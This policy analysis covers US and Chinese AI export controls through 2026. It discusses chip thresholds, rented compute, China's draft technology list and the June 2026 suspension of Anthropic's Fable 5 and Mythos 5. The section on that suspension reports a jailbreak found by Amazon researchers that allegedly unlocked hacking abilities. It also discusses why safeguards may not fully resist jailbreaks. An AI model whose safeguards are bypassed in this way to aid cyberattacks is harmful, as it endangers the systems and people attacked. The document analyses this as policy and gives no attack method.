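On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, began requiring a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. BIS said that China was using advanced computing to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the wider aim was to keep "as large of a lead as possible", and that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough.

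The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the data exchange and selling the altered chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS closed this gap in October 2023, but Chinese companies had been buying the chips for about a year by then. DeepSeek reported that it used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

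BIS now measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillions of operations it performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit values, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The main limit since 2023 has been 4,800. Nvidia's H20, designed for China, has a TPP of about 2,400. But running a finished model depends heavily on how fast a chip reads its memory, and the H20 does that faster than the H100. A chip well below the limit can therefore be very good for running models even if it is poor for training them.

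In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended chip export controls to most of the world with its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo stayed cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel and the Gulf states, each had a standard cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

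The diffusion rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models. Training a model of that size would take roughly 16,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed for six months. According to CCID's (赛迪智库) Chinese translation of the rule, *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), BIS thought the wider controls were necessary for national security and added licence exceptions to help chips reach customers who raised no concerns.

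The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the diffusion rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. BIS said the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by making them "second-tier". According to Morrison Foerster, industry and American partners had also protested. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied. The repeal also deleted the control list's entry for model weights. Commerce would now have to use other powers to stop an export of weights, as it did for running models in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

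### Selling as a policy

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models, software and security tools for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects with financing and diplomacy. The order's stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

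The largest early deals were in the Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. In November the Commerce Department approved sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on security and reporting conditions. By Nvidia's published figures, each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 60,000. G42's full allotment would total about 2.1 billion TPP, more than two and a half times the diffusion rule's ordinary cap for the entire country.

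Policy on China changed even more. Soon after the government lifted its ban on selling the H20 there in the summer of 2025, Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, argued that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best ones. In December, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and therefore more than three times the 2023 limit.

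In January 2026, BIS published terms for exporting the H200 to China. It would consider each application separately, an independent US laboratory would test the chips, and China could buy no more than half the volume sold to American customers. The government's share rose to 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects the money as an import tariff when the chips enter the country for testing. This gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, which can conflict with BIS's job of judging their military risk.

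### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that export controls barred anyone from shipping to them. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China was using foreign cloud services to bypass the controls and was also lawfully buying large volumes of advanced chips. On 19 November 2026, BIS extended its controls to rented computing power, saying that Chinese companies could use it to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons or cyber-espionage.

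According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement starts when a data centre provides companies from embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP, and several linked data centres count as one. The threshold equals about 760 H100s. At the same 40% of top speed, these would need around ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a company that stays below the threshold can't train a frontier model.

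A Chinese company limited to 760 H100s abroad could still run a large model. If 64 H100s are enough for one copy of Kimi K3, then 760 can run 11 copies, which might be enough for a military intelligence office. A company could also rent below the threshold at several unconnected sites. That would not help much with training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connecting the sites would make them count as one. But separate sites can easily divide the work of answering users' questions. The rule is therefore much better at stopping Chinese companies from training large models abroad than at stopping them from using models there.

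BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, because it considers them less dangerous. The same chips can train a language model, so the exemption's reliability depends on how well the data centre checks what its customers run.

The November rule also applies if a data centre changes its customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes contestable claims about the legal status of some earlier deals, so operators may also disagree with the bureau about past business.

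A separate part of the rule restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips going to embargoed countries and many others, including the Gulf states. It also extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to other buyers. In these five countries, companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if they report their shipments. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. The five added countries were all in the diffusion rule's middle tier, so the administration has brought back part of a policy it abandoned because it offended such countries.

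The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A Malaysian data-centre operator has to wait for a licence, but Microsoft can ship chips to its own centre nearby. The security argument for this is that Washington can punish Microsoft more easily than it can a foreign firm. The exemption also benefits the United States commercially, and BIS says in the same announcement that it wants the whole world to adopt American technology. Governments in the region may reasonably suspect that security is only part of the motive.

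### Does denial slow China's military AI?

Denying a country chips is meant to weaken the models it trains, and therefore the models its armed forces can use. There is good evidence for the first step. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. AsiaOne also credits export controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, but says Chinese companies are finding ways around the controls.

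Smuggling weakens the controls, but nobody knows by how much. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips reached China in the three months after the April 2025 ban on the H20. At $30,000 to $60,000 a chip, including a share of the server, that is about 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 67,000 to 133,000 a year if the rate continued. CNAS's central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips. The two figures cover different periods, and the ban probably caused a rush to buy, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate.

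Prosecutors have found far less. In December 2025 the Justice Department described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. In December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*.

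Legal sales may have mattered as much as smuggling. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2024 that Nvidia would sell about a million H20s in China that year, with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 2.4 billion. If the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimated were smuggled had all been as fast as an H100, their combined TPP would have been about 2.2 billion. Perfect enforcement against smuggling would then have removed only about half of the combined supply. The H20s were also the better chips for running models.

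It is harder to show that denial affects military AI in particular. The measured lag of four to nine months is between publicly released models, and Chinese armed forces can use any of the Chinese ones. The controls probably do little to slow drone software. They should matter most for military uses that depend on the best general models, such as cyber operations, where Kimi K3 still lagged.

Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first of these controls, so it would have subsidised its chip industry even without them. Critics say that the controls made China build this industry. The controls did give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei when they could not buy from Nvidia, and the larger domestic market may have sped the industry up. But Huawei's output of AI chips is still tiny compared with that of its American competitors. So far,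 the controls have deprived China of more computing power than its own factories have replaced.

### Does selling create dependence?

Supporters of chip exports argue that sales pay for the seller's research and that customers who build on American chips will find it hard to switch to another supplier.

The first claim is weak in Nvidia's case. China supplied about 13% of the company's revenue in the year to January 2025. Nvidia then lost most of its AI chip sales there, yet its total revenue grew by about two-thirds over the following year, so it had enough money for research. When factories can't meet demand, a chip sold to China may be one that an American company can't buy. If the United States has nine times China's computing power, as Parrack estimates, moving a tenth of their combined total from American to Chinese buyers changes the ratio from 9:1 to 4:1. BIS's volume limit reduces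 this problem but does not remove it.

Chinese developers do depend on Nvidia, as DeepSeek's return to its chips suggests. They have years of code written for those chips, and switching takes time. But Chinese officials know this too. In July 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, then discouraged companies from buying it. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese customs officers had orders not to let H200s in, though Beijing later approved some purchases. Repeated reversals in American policy have given Beijing good reason to keep limiting its dependence.

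The case for selling is stronger in countries that are not rivals. The Emirati AI company G42 said in early 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, shortly before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. At the time, G42 was still unsure of getting American chips. The United States therefore had influence because it could refuse to supply them, and it will have less influence over customers who already have all the chips they need. Spreading deliveries over several years preserves more influence than approving them all at once.

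The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November 2026 that American companies large and small were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs want the government to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models. They warn that removing Chinese models later would take years.

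This is a problem for both theories. Chip controls limit how many users a Chinese company can serve from its own data centres, but the customers of an open-weight model supply their own chips, which are often American. A developer with few chips can therefore still win customers abroad. Selling American chips does not guarantee customers for American models either, since a data centre full of Nvidia's chips can run Chinese models such as Qwen as well as any others.

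The House report may overstate how dependent these companies are. Nobody in China can switch off a model that Airbnb runs on its own machines, and Airbnb can replace it if its software is flexible enough to work with another. The greater risks are flaws or hidden behaviour in the model, especially if it has access to sensitive systems. Those risks justify the restrictions on government work better than they would justify a general ban.

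### China's Announcement No. 48

China is now deciding how far to restrict exports of AI technology. In July 2026, the commerce ministry was consulting companies about controls on models, training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine (商务部, 2026). It would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26 by requiring an export licence.

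Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, goes through the AI entries in the draft's annex.

| Field | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data"; core technology of models that meet any one of three thresholds |
| Agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) | High-performing agents mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Agents above set levels, such as planning 20 or more steps or coordinating 60 or more agents |
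| Chips | None | Design technology for advanced processors and memory, including some at 14 nanometres or below |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for connecting and running 10,000 or more AI chips |
| Hacking | Generating and altering malicious code | Finding software flaws with AI |

"Core data" and "important data" are categories in China's data security law. Core data is the more sensitive category and covers data that bears on national security and the main parts of the economy.

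The three thresholds for large models are 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and a place among the world's ten most capable models. A model can meet one threshold and fall far short of another. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each piece of text, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter in use for each piece. If a model has two trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each piece of text, and trains on 30 trillion pieces, its training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft would restrict this model because of its size, although its training used less than a tenth of the threshold number of operations.

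The top-ten test is the hardest to apply, because a model's rank depends on which benchmarks officials choose. A model can also drop out of the top ten simply because a foreign competitor releases a better one. The thresholds for agents are more exact but not always demanding. One requires an agent to plan at least 20 subtasks and succeed at 90% or more of them. An agent with an independent 90% chance of success on each subtask would complete all 20 only about 12% of the time.

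*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models with more than two trillion parameters. The restriction would hardly affect their open versions, because the ministry exempts technology already public through open release or academic papers. Rong notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but in the top ten. It is exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also exceeds two trillion parameters, is not exempt because it is closed.

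New open releases would need a licence but would get it automatically. The ministry's spokesperson said exporters could generally proceed as soon as they had filed, in an interview published by CCTV News (央视新闻) as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Automatic licences would also cover Chinese companies' own data centres abroad, joint research using foreign resources, and the manufacture of Chinese chip designs in foreign factories. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers would need an ordinary licence. Hosted access, small versions that run on a user's own device, and most products made with the listed technologies would need no licence, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

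The prohibitions and licence requirements are still a draft. The public could comment until 15 November, and the announcement gives no date for a final list. However, companies have had to register since 16 October and must keep doing so until the final version takes effect. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, where, for what purpose and at what expected price. This applies whether the company sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, even if the deal began before 16 October. Registration gives officials a chance to step in before a deal closes, but it is not a request for permission.

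Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account of the state broadcaster, says in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that two companies, DeepSeek and MiniMax, have already registered and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. The account was defending the policy, so it had good reason to pick two easy cases.

Beijing wants to prevent deals like Meta's purchase of Manus. The company developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 they ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Under the new procedure, a company in its position would have to register with officials before a foreign buyer took control.

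### What each government keeps back

| What leaves the country | United States, December 2026 | China's draft list |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Licence for embargoed countries such as China, for many others including the Gulf states, and for the five diversion-risk countries | Not covered |
| Rented computing power | Licence above 12 million TPP for companies from embargoed countries | Automatic licence for Chinese firms' own centres abroad |
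| Closed model weights | No list entry of their own | Licence above any one of three thresholds |
| New open-weight models | No general control | Automatic licence |
| Sale of a company that owns restricted technology | Export licences and other reviews may apply | Covered if a foreign owner takes control |

The American controls depend mostly on who will use the technology. An H100 chip needs a licence for export to Shanghai but not to London. China says that its list targets no country, and Yuyuan Tantian contrasts the list's measurable thresholds with Washington's division of the world into friends and rivals. That contrast is partly fair, but China also favours some countries. The ministry promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

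Each government is strictest about what it fears losing. The United States leads in computing power and worries that China will use it for weapons and espionage. China has fewer chips but many strong models, and it benefits when foreigners build on them. It is more concerned about losing the data, engineers and designs behind the models. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, as saying the catalogue should stop others from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. The same concern explains why the draft covers chip designs well behind the best American ones. Rong thinks the aim is to stop foreign partners from acquiring them through joint ventures.

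China's rules for open release make sense as a way to protect an industry, but they are a weak safeguard against proliferation. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign hospital, but would get a licence automatically if it published the same model to everyone, including armed groups. The American diffusion rule had a similar gap, since it controlled closed weights and exempted open ones.

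Both governments regard the spread of cyberattack capabilities as dangerous. China's ministry says it wants to keep malware tools away from armed groups and other malicious users, and the same fear motivated the American restrictions on Anthropic's models. But general-purpose models, such as Zhipu's newest, can have these capabilities too. China's draft would prohibit the export of a program made to generate malicious code, yet it could give an automatic licence to a general-purpose model that writes the same code on request. To close this gap, officials would have to test models for dangerous abilities before release, which the published thresholds for large models do not require.

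## Sharing frontier models that can find security flaws

The US government restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days in June 2026 because it feared their ability to find and exploit software flaws. It also has to decide what to do with the flaws such models find, and it has an older procedure for doing so.

### From restricted release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Mythos in April through a programme called Glasswing, whose members were to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes 12 launch partners, all American technology or financial firms, and about 40 more American companies that joined in consultation with US security agencies. The White House objected to an early plan to expand the programme, but by early June it had approved 111 more organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic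 later told officials that it had added about 50 others, according to the Washington Post.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers would give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory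 licensing of new models.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement for an "individually-validated license" and reports a threat of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it had disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its older models stayed available.

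On 26 June, the Commerce Department sent a second letter that let more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases Anthropic’s powerful model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Commerce reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

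The controls ended on 30 June. The next day, Fable 5 returned to general sale and Anthropic announced that it had restored access to both models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the company was still working with the government to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones. The interruption therefore probably lasted longer than 18 days for some allied defenders.

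### What set it off

The dates and the licence requirement are well documented, but the government's reasons are not. Amazon researchers testing Fable had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. Two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on 11 June, and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

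Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said such assessments were the job of another Commerce office, CAISI, and would neither confirm nor deny Amazon's role. His testimony is on the record, unlike most accounts of the episode, but he didn't say what the evaluation found.

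David Sacks, a Trump adviser, posted the administration's account, which conflicts with Anthropic's on almost every important point. Tom's Hardware summarises his post in *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*.

| Question | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It opened the way to Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities (Sacks) | It exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
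| Did Anthropic have a chance to respond? | Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Sacks) | Officials called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes and gave no details (unnamed source) |
| Did the release surprise the government? | Anthropic showed a "lack of seriousness" about it (unnamed source) | It had announced the date to officials several times and nobody objected (unnamed source) |

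The public evidence on the jailbreak favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most serious result. But Anthropic gave Moussouris the report and ran those tests itself. Amazon does not discuss what it tells governments.

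The jailbreak may also have been only the last of several causes. According to the Post, one of the 50 late additions to Glasswing was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China, and the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic says Anthropic cut the company off soon after officials asked. Other reports named the company as SK Telecom, which says there is no basis for linking it with China. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed Anthropic's reaction to the warning. If that is right, the government acted partly because it no longer trusted Anthropic, and new safeguards alone would not have satisfied it.

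### The case for the June order

Anthropic's statements provide the best argument for the order. The company had judged that Mythos's hacking abilities were too dangerous for the public. Fable was the same model with safeguards, and Anthropic believes that nobody can currently make safeguards fully resistant to jailbreaks. It expects someone to find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. A government can restore hosted access after a mistaken shutdown, but it can't take back an attack tool that a foreign spy agency has already built with the model. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Loveless describes the policy as stopping the export first and settling the technical merits later.

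This is a good argument for a short shutdown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day of the shutdown does users 1 unit of harm, and that a hostile agency with full use of the model would do 500 units. A two-day pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing that agency's harm, but an 18-day pause needs more than a 3.6% chance. In two days, officials could probably have checked whether weaker models gave the same results. If the weaker models did, keeping Fable offline for another 16 days protected very little.

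Supporters can answer that the government used the time to get better safeguards and firmer promises. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong too. The promises may matter more. Anthropic agreed to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, warn them quickly of serious jailbreaks, and set aside computing power for government testing.

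An administration official gave Axios a broader justification, that the government should harden its own systems before anybody releases a model at Mythos's level. That is a sensible reason for the pre-release delay that the executive order had just offered developers, but a weaker one for withdrawing a model three days after release, particularly if Anthropic had told officials the date in advance.

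### The case against it, and the replies

Anthropic was already blocking users in adversary countries, according to Axios, so the order mainly took the models from Americans and allies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss hurt allies' cyber capabilities. Governments had met this problem before, after members of the Wassenaar Arrangement put intrusion software on their control list in 2013. Security researchers complained that they might need a licence to warn a colleague abroad about a flaw. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for disclosing flaws and responding to attacks, but the first letter to Anthropic included no similar exemption.

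The practical loss to defenders may have been modest. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as outdated systems, and that models may be finding flaws faster than organisations can repair them. A security team with a six-month backlog of repairs loses little if it stops finding new flaws for 18 days. Being unable to plan around the tool is a bigger problem, and the shutdown made planning harder for every foreign customer.

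The government also never published its criteria. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because they did not reach Mythos's level, but developers had no way of knowing what that level was. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration increasingly made policy through private letters. Anthropic says it would accept the government having the power to block unsafe releases if the law set out a transparent process for using it.

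Officials have a fair reason to keep the test secret. A published test would show rivals which hacking skills worry American agencies most, and developers could train models to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI* suggests keeping the test classified but publishing a rough threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. BIS already publishes performance thresholds for chips. According to Mayer Brown, BIS could also list models above stated thresholds in a temporary category it keeps for new technologies.

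The third objection is commercial. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that abruptly taking the best models from foreigners made the American AI Exports Program irrelevant. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits like these could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors. Chinese open-weight models did gain users in 2026, but that growth began before June, and no published figure seems to isolate the effect of the shutdown. A safer conclusion is that foreign buyers now have another reason to keep a Chinese model as a backup, since an 18-day interruption could matter more to a bank or a power company than a small difference in quality.

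### Treating a question and an answer as an export

According to Mayer Brown, the 12 June letter was new because Commerce treated the model itself as a controlled item, whereas earlier rules had covered weights or source code, and because it treated access to the model as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things the government might have been trying to control.

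Controlling the weights fits the law best but would have achieved the least, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The rule would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Controlling dangerous answers is more promising. The export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which might include instructions for a controlled attack tool. But that covers only some answers, and to justify banning all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate out the dangerous ones.

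Controlling all access has the weakest legal basis, because reading a model's reply is probably not a "release" of technology. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* traces the bill partly to a perceived gap in the bureau's authority. BIS's opinions make it hard to argue that the bill would only confirm a power the bureau already has.

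Rozenshtein still finds the government's authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. According to Harvard Law Review, Legion argues that a model's answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects. A week later Commerce withdrew the controls, which may leave the court with nothing to decide. The November rule on rented chips doesn't settle whether the government had the authority either, since it mainly regulates the supply of physical chips to data centres.

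A government power can be effective even when its legal basis is uncertain. A company might win in court after a year, but it had 90 minutes to respond to the first warning and faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter. The legal theory also has a perverse effect, because the government used its strongest control on the form of release that is easiest to watch and withdraw, while the control did not cover open-weight models.

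### The unpublished framework and allied access

Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

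Critics disagree about how voluntary the framework is. Just Security argues that mandatory licensing would need a basis in statute, and the executive order cites none. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result an involuntary approval system, citing the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6. Both can be right. The order creates no legal duty to cooperate, but when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal".

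Allied governments have even less information than American developers. The 26 June exemption covered American institutions and their foreign employees, so a Canadian engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos, but a Canadian power company could not. The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the shutdown before the G7 summit as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology. European officials renewed calls for "AI sovereignty", much as Europe had paid for the Galileo satellite system to avoid depending on GPS.

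Britain's experience suggests that access narrowed after June. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable's safeguards before the June release, but didn't get to do the same for Mythos 5.1. The new framework may explain the change, but so could Anthropic's schedule or priorities. Allies haven't seen the framework, so they can't plan for it.

### Keeping or disclosing a flaw

The US government can find software flaws with the same models it restricts, and it also learns of flaws from spies, contractors and companies. It can tell the software's maker about a flaw, who then repairs it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign networks. Officials decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the White House described in a 2017 charter. "Equities" is the government's word for different agencies' interests in a decision.

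An agency that learns of a new flaw unknown to the public submits it to the NSA, which acts as the secretariat. The submitting agency also recommends whether to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. Other agencies with an interest have five working days to agree or object. If the agencies' specialists can't settle a disagreement, it goes to a board that includes the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, State, Treasury and Commerce. The board votes if it can't reach consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. After a decision to disclose, officials try to inform the product's maker within seven working days. The board reconsiders every year each flaw it has kept secret.

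The charter lists four groups of criteria:

- defence: how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a repair
- intelligence, policing and military operations: how useful the flaw is, and whether the agencies have another way to get the same result
- commerce: how much it would hurt relations with companies if they learned that the government had kept the flaw
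- international relations: how much it would hurt relations with other countries

The charter does not specify how much weight each group should get. It allows options between silence and full disclosure, such as telling allied governments in secret or publishing protective advice without describing the flaw.

The US government has published few counts of the flaws it discloses. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. In 2025 the government released its first annual figure, which showed that it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including 10 that its review board had kept secret in earlier years. It did not say how many it was still keeping secret, so outsiders can't calculate the share it disclosed. Readers also can't tell from a count which flaws matter most. The NSA used one Windows flaw for more than five years and warned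 Microsoft only after somebody had stolen the tool that exploited it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through that flaw and disrupted British hospitals, although Microsoft had issued a patch two months earlier.

Better models strengthen the case for disclosing flaws, because a secret flaw is valuable only until somebody else finds it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated that outsiders find about 6% of a stock of secret flaws each year. At that rate, a flaw has an even chance of staying secret for 11 years. If cheap models raised the rate to 80% a year, that period would fall to about five months. Nobody has measured the rate with today's models, but Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Other models will presumably find many of the same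 flaws.

The board would also struggle to review so many flaws. If models found 1,000 flaws a month and the board spent ten minutes on each, it would need 167 hours, about a full working month. Officials would have to disclose most flaws automatically and review only a few exceptional ones.

Executive Order 14409 created a second route by directing the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and willing companies, to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of repairs. The order doesn't mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process or say whether the NSA may exploit a flaw that a company has submitted but the maker hasn't yet repaired. Anthropic has promised to take part. Other companies may hesitate, especially those with foreign customers who would want to know whether the NSA may exploit such flaws.

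### The December 2026 cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about a much more serious kind of flaw. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

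Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December, federal agencies warned the public and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes the agencies as referring to discoveries by "American SI companies" (SI, for Super Intelligence, is now the federal term for AI). The Record reported that week that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which US officials had briefed, had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. The companies identified themselves as the source on 5 December.

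The companies have not named the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods either. The Rupture Brief reports that they are also withholding the exact dates of discovery. So the public can't tell whether the government had this knowledge to itself for two weeks or for several months.

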